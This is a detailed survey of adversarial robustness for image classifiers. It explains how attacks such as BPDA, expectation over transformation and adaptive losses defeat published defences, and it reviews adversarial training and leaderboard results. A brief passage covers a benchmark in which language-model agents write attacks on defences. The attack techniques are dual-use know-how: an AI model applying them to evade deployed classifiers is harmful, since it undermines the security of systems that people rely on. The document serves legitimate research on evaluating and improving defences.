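Defensive distillation, which the Carlini-Wagner attack defeated, is the best-known case. It trains one network, then trains another on the first one's probabilities (say "truck 80%, car 15%") instead of plain labels. This was meant to make the output change less steeply around each picture. During training, the softmax divides all logits by a "temperature" T, which is set back to 1 afterwards. Suppose T was 100 and the network learned to put the correct class ahead by 5 after the division. Its raw logits are then 500 apart, and at T = 1 the other class gets a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷, which ordinary 32-bit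 arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero too, so PGD can't use it to decide how to change the picture.

Temperature does not change which class has the highest logit, however, so the network still makes the same mistakes. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that an attacker can break distillation simply by dividing the logits by a large constant.

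### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three ways a defence's design can cause it. The model may contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may make random choices at test time, so that a gradient computed for one draw may not be useful for the next. Or it may repeat a computation many times, which makes the gradient vanish or explode.

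*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that a defence can look much stronger under one attack than under another. One CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy kept 79.67% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, so it looked almost invulnerable. A targeted version of Auto-PGD with the logit-ratio loss reduced its accuracy to 41.16%, and a random search that used no gradients reduced it to 47.99%. The model was somewhat robust, but only about half as robust as the first attack suggested.

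A masked gradient hinders attacks that follow the gradient, but it does not change the model's decisions. The attacker can still change the loss, query the model, or attack a similar model without the obstacle. Athalye and colleagues also developed ways around the three causes of masking, which are blocked steps, randomness and long chains of computation. For a long chain, the attacker searches only among pictures that the chain would leave unchanged, so the gradient does not have to pass through it.

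### Preprocessing, and a stand-in for the blocked step

Preprocessing defences alter each image before it reaches the classifier, to remove small perturbations while keeping the content. Simple ones compress the image as a JPEG, crop and rescale it, or reduce the number of colour levels. More elaborate ones delete random pixels and fill the gaps smoothly, or rebuild the image from small pieces of clean images.

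Take a defence g that rounds every colour value to one of eight levels (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on). A value of 0.37 becomes 3/7, or about 0.43. At 0.38 it still becomes 3/7, so the derivative of g is zero and no gradient gets through. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets round this. The attacker runs the picture through the real g on the way forward, but on the way back treats g as if it had returned its input unchanged:

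∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

If this gradient points downwards, the attacker lowers the value from 0.37 step by step. Just below 0.357, the rounded value drops from 3/7 (about 0.43) to 2/7 (about 0.29). A budget of 8/255 allows the attacker to go down to 0.339, so the change to the original value is within the budget, and rounding makes it much larger.

The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out. Replacing g(x) with x in the backward pass works here because the two are close. When they are not, the attacker needs a different approximation. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each colour value with a row of bits (0.66 becomes 1111110000), so Athalye and colleagues used a continuous version of this encoding for the backward pass. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA is not a general method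 for arbitrary non-differentiable functions, because the function it approximates must already be almost differentiable.

The best of five input transformations had a reported accuracy of over 60% on ImageNet under attack, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 0%. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding from 80% to 30% when it was combined with adversarial training, and from 50% to 0% when it was not.

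### Randomisation, and averaging over it

A randomised defence makes a new random choice for every input, so that a change computed for one choice might fail on the next. One such defence resized each 299×299 picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331×331 frame. Another, stochastic activation pruning, randomly set some of the network's internal values to zero.

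The attacker usually knows the distribution of these choices, though not the next draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore looks for a change that works on average. If t is a random transformation, then

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n)·(∇f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇f(tₙ(x))).

At each step of PGD, the attacker draws n transformations, computes a gradient for each, and moves along the average gradient. Setting n = 10 was enough to reduce the accuracy of a model defended by activation pruning to 0% at ε = 0.031.

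The designers of random resizing had considered an attack over many random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Under their own strongest attack, the model still correctly classified 32.8% of the pictures it had originally got right. Athalye and colleagues used EOT, which does attack over many random choices, and reduced this to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

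Attacks on some defences need both remedies. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture with a matrix method that blocks the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced its designers' BPDA attack, which left 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they also averaged over 40 random deletions at each step, accuracy fell to 15%. They then attacked the classifier without its preprocessing and still could not get accuracy below 10%, so training on damaged pictures had apparently made it slightly robust.

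Randomness can also be a weakness. One defence in the same study misclassified unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, and its errors varied between attempts. An attacker could submit the same digit repeatedly until the model got it wrong.

### Purification with generative models

Purification uses a generative model trained on ordinary pictures to replace a suspicious picture with a more typical one. PixelDefend searches within the perturbation budget around the input for the picture to which its generative model assigns the highest probability, then passes that picture to the classifier. Its designers reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. They thought attacking the whole system was impractical because the gradient would vanish over so many repeated computations. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid computing the gradient through those steps, which reduced accuracy to 9%.

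Defense-GAN uses a network that generates pictures of digits, searches for the generated picture closest to the input, and classifies that picture instead. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the pictures the generator can produce. A perfect search would return these unchanged, but the actual search often altered them, so the attack failed. A further attack with BPDA succeeded 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy on MNIST. Defense-GAN may therefore have benefited from a flaw in its search, and the 55% is an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

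These defences were among nine that Athalye and colleagues examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The nine were all the accepted defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute their claims. Because the nine were not selected for weakness, seven out of nine is decent evidence of how common the problem was at the time.

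### Detection

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Three used a network trained to recognise altered pictures. Three used principal component analysis, which describes a picture as a sum of patterns ranked by how much they vary across the data. Two compared statistical distributions, and two relied on blurring or random changes.

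One detector was an MNIST classifier retrained with an eleventh class, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of the examples that Carlini and Wagner had made for the original network. When they attacked the retrained network itself, every attack succeeded, and the average ℓ2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Where the detector was a separate network, they merged the two into one imaginary classifier. Its extra "adversarial" logit was

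(D + 1) × (the highest class logit),

where D is the detector's score, positive for "adversarial" and negative for "clean". If the highest class logit is 9 and D is 0.5, the extra logit is 13.5 and "adversarial" wins. If D is −0.2, the extra logit is 7.2, so the ordinary class wins and the picture gets through. The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on this merged classifier therefore fools the classifier and the detector together. It succeeded on every picture.

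Real attackers may not have the detector's weights, so Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker who knew the design of the eleventh-class defence but had to train a copy on different data. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against an undefended model, with changes only 4% larger.

Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their designers had reported, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. Against an attacker who knew everything about the defence, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Part of the apparent success came from a peculiarity of MNIST. The border pixels of its digits are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks change them, so one detector was in effect checking whether those pixels were zero. On CIFAR-10, the same method found no difference between clean and adversarial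 images.

Tramèr and colleagues explain why so many detectors seem to work at first. PGD keeps raising the loss, so it tends to produce errors with unusually high confidence. Attacks that minimise the change to a picture produce examples close to a class boundary, where a little random noise flips the label. A detector can catch both kinds by checking for unusually high confidence and for labels that flip under noise. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. With some averaging over noise, this always fooled the classifier, and a detector whose designers had claimed a 71.4% detection rate caught none of the altered pictures.

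### One ensemble, from 48.4% to zero

An ensemble combines several models, so an attacker has to fool most of them at once. "Ensemble diversity" trains its networks together to spread probability differently over the wrong classes, so a change that fools one network is less likely to fool the rest. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% at ε = 0.01, after tests with a long list of attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed odd results in that evaluation. At ε = 0.02, the ensemble scored higher than a strong adversarially trained model, 30.4% against 27.8%. An attack that started from the original picture also did better than PGD, which differs only in starting from a random point. Both attacks took ten steps of size ε/10. Those steps add up to ε, so a pixel value that starts near one end of its allowed range cannot reach the other.

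They kept the trained model and improved the attack:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per picture | 7% |
| Added an attack that starts from a misclassified picture and moves towards the original | 5% |
| Repeated that attack on the remaining pictures | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference, which suggests that it had converged. Removing the last 7% of accuracy took a different kind of search as well as more runs. The long list of attacks in the original evaluation had helped little, because several were close relatives of PGD and failed for the same reason. The defence's final accuracy is 0% at a perturbation budget less than a third of the usual 8/255.

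### Thirteen defences that had tried to do it properly

This ensemble was one of thirteen defences in the study, all from leading conferences. By then, nearly all papers proposing new defences included tests against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues still found a stronger attack on each of the thirteen, using only known techniques. They contacted the designers of every defence, and those of twelve replied and confirmed the results. The researchers chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the results don't show what share of all defences would fail.

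The table compares claims and re-evaluations on CIFAR-10, all at a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding + adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| ME-Net + adversarial training | about 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference + adversarial training | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
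| k-winners-take-all + adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes (an ensemble) | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Adversarially trained detectors used as a classifier | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Mixup inference blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the model's predictions on the blends. Adversarial training alone already gave the model 42.5% robust accuracy, and the blending added almost nothing.

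K-winners-take-all masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can change which values are kept. These changes make the loss jump abruptly, and the gradient gives an attacker only the slope very close to the current input. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, which revealed the overall slope.

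All five entries that include adversarial training ended up below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone. With mixup inference, the underlying model was already below that figure. Although the other four networks differ, they probably all fell short because the attack that generated their training examples was too weak against the altered model, so the model never learned to resist strong attacks.

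### AutoAttack

Hand-built attacks take time and skill, and two testers may get different results for the same defence. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps and halves them at set checkpoints if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, then continues from the best point so far.
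- Auto-PGD with the logit-ratio loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack, which changes random square regions, keeps whatever lowers the margin of the correct class, and uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts a picture as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. If one attack fools a model on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half, the model's robust accuracy is therefore 0%, not 50%.

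Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. In the remaining case, its figure was 0.03 points higher than that of an attack that needed much more computation. On a k-winners-take-all model, FAB had no effect, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, lower than either version of Auto-PGD did. AutoAttack, which combines all four, reduced it to 18.50%.

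For k-winners-take-all, the tailored attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% (possibly on a different trained copy). AutoAttack had covered four of the thirteen defences, and it only partially broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also can't test detectors without modification. Croce and Hein themselves call it a minimal test for new defences. Any fixed test is easier to pass than an adaptive attack, because a designer can, by accident or on purpose, build a defence that stops the attacks in the test but still isn't robust.

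AutoAttack is also slow on large models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, report that it took 5.4 hours to test one large model on 1,000 pictures. They propose a score that compares the edges in a picture with the places where the model's gradient is strong. The score ranked 14 models in 18.2 seconds and, over several groups of models, ordered about 84% of pairs the same way as attack-based tests. It is useful for choosing which models to test first, but it doesn't measure any model's robust accuracy.

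### Signs of a bad evaluation

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

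The error-correcting codes defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5. At that budget an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square by setting every pixel value to 0.5. No classifier can then exceed 10% accuracy, so the attack used in the evaluation must have failed. It failed because the code contained a numerically unstable sequence of logarithms and exponentials. With thermometer encoding, accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack but 67% on examples transferred from another model, which is another sign of a failed attack.

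Passing all five checks proves little because the signs don't cover every case of masking, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledged. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) later criticised researchers who treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise.

These studies give fairly consistent advice on what to do. Besides a threat model and an adaptive attack, a defence needs an exact claim, public code and a public trained model. If its designers change it after the test, they have to attack it again. Tramèr and colleagues add that the attack should be as simple as possible, ideally plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. A good loss rises only when the attack comes closer to success. The designers of the adversarially trained detectors had maximised the highest score among the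 wrong classes, but an attack can raise that score without coming closer to success if the correct class's score rises just as much. Aiming at one wrong class at a time cut the robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

### Defending a service instead of a model

Defenders often object that these tests assume too strong an attacker. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, argue that white-box assumptions are frequently unrealistic for a model that users reach only through a remote service. Athalye and colleagues reject limits on an attacker's computing power, since a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. But the effort of attacking a remote service is measured in queries, and the service can also check a user's history for suspicious patterns.

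One defence for such services, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), leaves the predicted label alone and falsifies the scores. A score-based attacker tries to shrink the margin L between the top class and the runner-up. The simplest version of AAA shows the attacker

2τ·⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L

instead of L, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and τ is a constant. With τ = 4, true margins of 7, 6 and 5 appear as 5, 6 and 7. The attacker is making progress but sees the margin grow, and so rejects the good changes.

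An attacker who knows this can maximise the displayed margin. A later version of AAA therefore mixes rising and falling stretches. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) defeated much of that defence too, with an attack that alternates between minimising and maximising the margin, switching whenever it stops making progress. Accuracy under attack on ImageNet fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

Fu and colleagues propose a replacement that cuts the curve into many short, disconnected pieces, so neither direction is reliable for long. They report that it keeps high accuracy under their own adaptive attacks. Javeri and colleagues instead alter the probabilities slightly for each query so that their gradient points away from the useful direction, while the top label stays the same. They aim to increase the number of queries an attack needs, and report success on two CNNs and a ViT.

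Neither defence removes any adversarial examples. Fu and colleagues say theirs has no effect on attackers who use only the labels, and an attacker with a good substitute model doesn't need the scores either. A claim to make one kind of attack harder can still be true and useful, but it has to hold up in adaptive tests by other people, and these defences are recent.

### Later breaks, and AI models as attackers

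The cycle of defence and re-evaluation continued after 2020. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combined a network's intermediate layers and several noisy, rescaled copies of each picture, and did well under AutoAttack. Later that year Zhang and colleagues found that the defence's randomness and its method of combining answers masked the gradients, and an adaptive attack removed most of the claimed robustness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed systems handling both images and text.

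Tramèr and colleagues wrote that no automated tool could ever evaluate defences comprehensively. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how far language models can do this. The model receives a paper describing a defence, along with the code, and has to write a program that produces adversarial examples. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. Finding the 51 was difficult because most of the code from 211 suitable papers would not run after a few hours of effort.

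At the launch in March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the teaching versions but only 13% of the published ones. The best agent on published defences reached 21%. Giving the models a paper that had already broken the defence did not help much. These scores are for models from early 2025, and current models may do better. The gap between the two sets of code is probably the more lasting result, since it suggests that success on tidy exercises can greatly overstate success on real research code.

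Testers can automatically check whether an attack on an image classifier has succeeded by confirming that the change is within the budget and the label is wrong. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue that research on language models has lost this advantage, because it is often unclear what counts as a small change or a harmful answer. Researchers may therefore find it harder to tell whether a defence has failed.

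## Adversarial training and its benchmark results

Of the nine ICLR defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, the only two whose claims survived were forms of adversarial training. This defence leaves the attacker's search unobstructed and changes the weights so that the search finds fewer adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

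Here θ is the model's weights, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training pictures x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. If the whole expression is small, the loss is low for nearly every picture the attacker could make within the budget.

In practice, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of perhaps 1,024 pictures, hold the weights still, and attack each picture with PGD. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of size 2/255 from a random start, within a budget of 8/255.
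2. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, using the original labels.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights to lower it.
4. Throw the altered pictures away. When the same photographs come up again, the weights will have changed, so the program attacks them afresh.

Step 3 treats the altered pictures as fixed, although different weights would have led to different alterations. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. Roughly, if the attack has found the alteration that maximises the loss, the gradient computed there is also the gradient of the maximum loss. PGD only approximates this maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, and the model can end up training on the wrong pictures if the attack is poor.

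The attack takes up most of the compute in adversarial training. An ordinary training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes through the network, because the backward pass takes twice as much as the forward pass. In a PGD step, the backward pass computes only the gradient for the pixels and takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so ten steps are equivalent to about 20 forward passes. The weight update brings the total to 23, nearly eight times as much as an ordinary step. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) count 27 forward passes for a popular variant called TRADES, nine times as much as an ordinary step.

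### TRADES and its weight

Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They divide a model's errors under attack into two groups. Some pictures it gets wrong even when nobody has altered them. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to a class boundary that an attacker can push them across. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

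L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are the same. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the clean picture and 60% on the altered one. The first term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With β = 5, the total is 1.24, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the divergence term.

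A higher β should therefore increase robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy, but the gain in robustness has a limit. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a ViT on CIFAR-10 with values of β from 2 to 6. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and fell to 70.69% with β = 6, while clean accuracy fell throughout this range, from 95.21% to 93.07%. Earlier work had found β = 5 best for CNNs, so β has to be tuned for each architecture.

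### One-step training and its sudden collapse

Replacing ten PGD steps with a single FGSM step cuts the computation to about five forward passes. Wong, Rice and Kolter made this work in *Fast is better than free* (2020) by starting FGSM from a random point. Their fairly small CNN has 43.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' much larger CNN.

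However, one-step training can fail abruptly. Robust accuracy rises for a while, and then accuracy under PGD drops almost to zero, often within a single pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or even improves. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. It is a form of gradient masking produced by the training itself, in which the loss becomes so curved that one large step no longer finds a harmful perturbation. For example, the loss might peak when the pixels have changed by 3 out of 255 and fall again by the time they have changed by 8. FGSM moves straight to 8 and misses the peak, while PGD takes smaller steps and finds it.

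A simple precaution is to run PGD on a few images during training and stop when accuracy drops. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead adds a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing in similar directions at neighbouring points, so a single-step attack stays reasonably effective. A small CNN trained this way reached 43.93%.

### Robust overfitting

Models trained with many-step attacks overfit gradually. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that robust accuracy keeps rising on the training pictures, but on test pictures it peaks partway through training and then declines. Continuing ordinary training for too long usually harms test accuracy much less.

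Their remedy was early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the best point in training instead of the last. They found that adding early stopping to the original method could match nearly all the gains of newer methods, including TRADES. TRADES beats Mądry and colleagues' model by nine points on the same architecture, and some of that lead probably comes from when each team stopped training.

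Early stopping requires images that the model hasn't trained on. One widely copied recipe sets aside 1,024 training images and attacks them with 40 steps of PGD after every epoch (one pass through the training data). More training images also help. Wu and colleagues trained a ViT without early stopping, and its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% when it trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images and 73.77% when nine tenths of its training images came from an image generator.

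### What RobustBench reports

For each model, RobustBench lists the clean accuracy, the accuracy under AutoAttack, and the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any accepted attack has produced. It ranks models by their best known robust accuracy. It also records the architecture and whether the training used extra data, not counting synthetic images. The leaderboard excludes randomised defences, models without usable gradients, and models that run an optimisation at test time.

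A model's ranking can depend on which of the two robust figures is used. MeanSparse is an add-on for finished models that removes small variations in a network's internal values. It raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack using BPDA reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the figure without the add-on. The apparent gain also disappeared under the adaptive attack for another CIFAR-10 model (71.07% without the add-on, 72.08% with it under AutoAttack and 68.94% under the adaptive attack) and on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard (42.67%, 44.78% and 42.25%, in the same order).

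Newer add-ons deserve the same caution. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) adds a final layer that classifies a picture by its distance from typical examples of each class, and reports that this improves leading adversarially trained models. Wang acknowledges that the layer masks gradients, and therefore tests it with attacks computed on several substitutes. This is better than running AutoAttack alone, but other researchers still need to try to break the defence.

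### From 44% to about 75% on CIFAR-10

The largest early gain after TRADES came from extra training data. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added real images from outside CIFAR-10 and reached 59.53% robust accuracy. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) provides a more direct comparison. Extra images raised its largest CNN's robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.

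Researchers then trained image generators on CIFAR-10's own training set and used them to produce millions of new labelled pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained three CNNs of increasing size on 100 million of these pictures. Robust accuracy was 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%, so a larger network helped, but by less each time.

The quality of the pictures matters as well as their number. Gowal and colleagues had used a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing random noise in stages. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used an improved one. With only 20 million pictures, the middle-sized CNN's score rose from 63.38% to 67.31%. The training settings also differed somewhat, so the better pictures may not explain the whole gain.

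Longer training has added a few more points, now that there are enough images to limit overfitting. Wu and colleagues' large ViT scored 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and about 75% after 10,000. Increasing the model's size from 85 million to 302 million weights had added less than a point at 2,000 epochs.

The table shows selected advances, all at a budget of 8/255 or very slightly less. WRN stands for WideResNet, a family of CNNs, and the two numbers after it are the network's depth and width, in that order.

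| Year | What was new | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues' PGD training | WRN-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra real pictures | WRN-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra real pictures, larger network | WRN-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated pictures | WRN-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
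| 2023 | 50 million better generated pictures | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated pictures, longer training | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | A ViT, 50 million generated pictures, longer training | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last row comes from Wu and colleagues' paper, not the leaderboard. (Their detailed results give 74.94%.)

### The best figures now

RobustBench has fallen behind the literature. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, noted in July 2026 that its newest model dated from 2024. The best results are therefore partly on the leaderboards and partly in papers:

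| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | First on RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 (2025) | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% | First on RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 (2025) | 82.45% | 44.07% | Wu and colleagues |
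| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse (2024) | 78.80% | 62.12% | Highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 (2024) | 83.9% | 71.0% | The AdvXL project |

Swin-L is a transformer that computes self-attention within small windows of the image. Its score of 62.12% is probably a little high, because adaptive attacks lowered MeanSparse's AutoAttack scores by two to three points on the CIFAR leaderboards. The ImageNet figures are not directly comparable with the others because the perturbation budget is half as large and the images are much bigger.

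### How far can scaling go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how robustness would grow with more computing power. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, using generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training images. Higher-quality generated images lower E and change B.

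With good pictures, the formula implies that the network and the dataset should grow at roughly the same rate. For 100 times the computing power, the network should have about 9 times as many weights and the dataset about 11 times as many pictures. By this standard, the previous record model, with 267 million weights, was too large for the computing power used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computing power to train a network with 79 million weights, which reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger model. This is good evidence for the formula within the range they tested. Their 73.71% model used more computing power.

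The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching human accuracy, which they also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best model used. This prediction extends far beyond the data and applies to WideResNets trained in this particular way.

To find out why there might be a ceiling, the team looked at the 2,629 test pictures (out of 10,000) on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three team members classified about 64% of them correctly on average. If people would get all the other pictures right, human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class, and some looked convincingly like a different one. Without the invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy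 rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

A budget of 8/255 does seem to let an attacker change what a small picture shows, so 100% accuracy is the wrong target at that budget. The exact ceiling is much less certain. The human figure comes from three members of the research team, a small and unrepresentative sample. They also made mistakes on the unaltered pictures, so the attack doesn't account for all of the 10% they got wrong. The figure also depends on the model AutoAttack targeted. Earlier research cited in the study found that examples made against robust networks fool people more easily, so a more robust model might produce a lower ceiling.

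The earlier *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) also gave reason for pessimism about computing power. It found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. Neither study rules out large gains from better architectures or training methods. Wu and colleagues' ViT beat the 73.71% record with fewer and slightly worse generated images, but only by about a point, so it did not test the predicted ceiling.

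### Vision transformers reach the leaderboards

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) produced the first transformers to do well on the CIFAR leaderboards. It used XCiT, a variant whose self-attention relates a picture's features to one another instead of its patches. ViTs normally train on heavily distorted and blended pictures, but this worked poorly with adversarial training. The recipe instead uses milder changes such as cropping and flipping, a stronger penalty on large weights, and an attack budget that grows gradually at the start of training.

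The largest XCiT reached 57.58% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, well below the 66% that WideResNets had already achieved. On CIFAR-100 it reached 35.08%, close to the best CNNs of the time. The model used extra data, so these results do not show that transformers could learn robustness from a small dataset alone.

Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), went much further on ImageNet with a method called AdvXL. They trained ViTs with up to a billion weights on more than a billion pictures from the web. These pictures have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses the fixed text half of CLIP, a model that maps matching pictures and captions to similar vectors. The attacker alters a picture to move its vector away from its caption's, and the ViT is trained to move it back.

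AdvXL trains in two stages to reduce the compute required. The longer first stage uses images shrunk to 112×112 or smaller and only one or two attack steps. The second, much shorter stage uses full-size images and three attack steps. In a small test on ImageNet alone, the first stage gave 39.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and adding the second raised it to 52.5%. For the largest model, training at full size with three steps throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

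That model, ViT-g/14, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, against 59.6% for the best earlier model in the comparison. It used about 12 times as much computation. Wang, Li and colleagues also trained smaller models that show where the gains came from:

| Model | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (1.3 million) | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 74.8% | 54.7% |
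| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | Larger ImageNet (13 million), same training length | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | Larger ImageNet, longer training | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | 400 million web pictures added, longer still | 80.5% | 62.2% |
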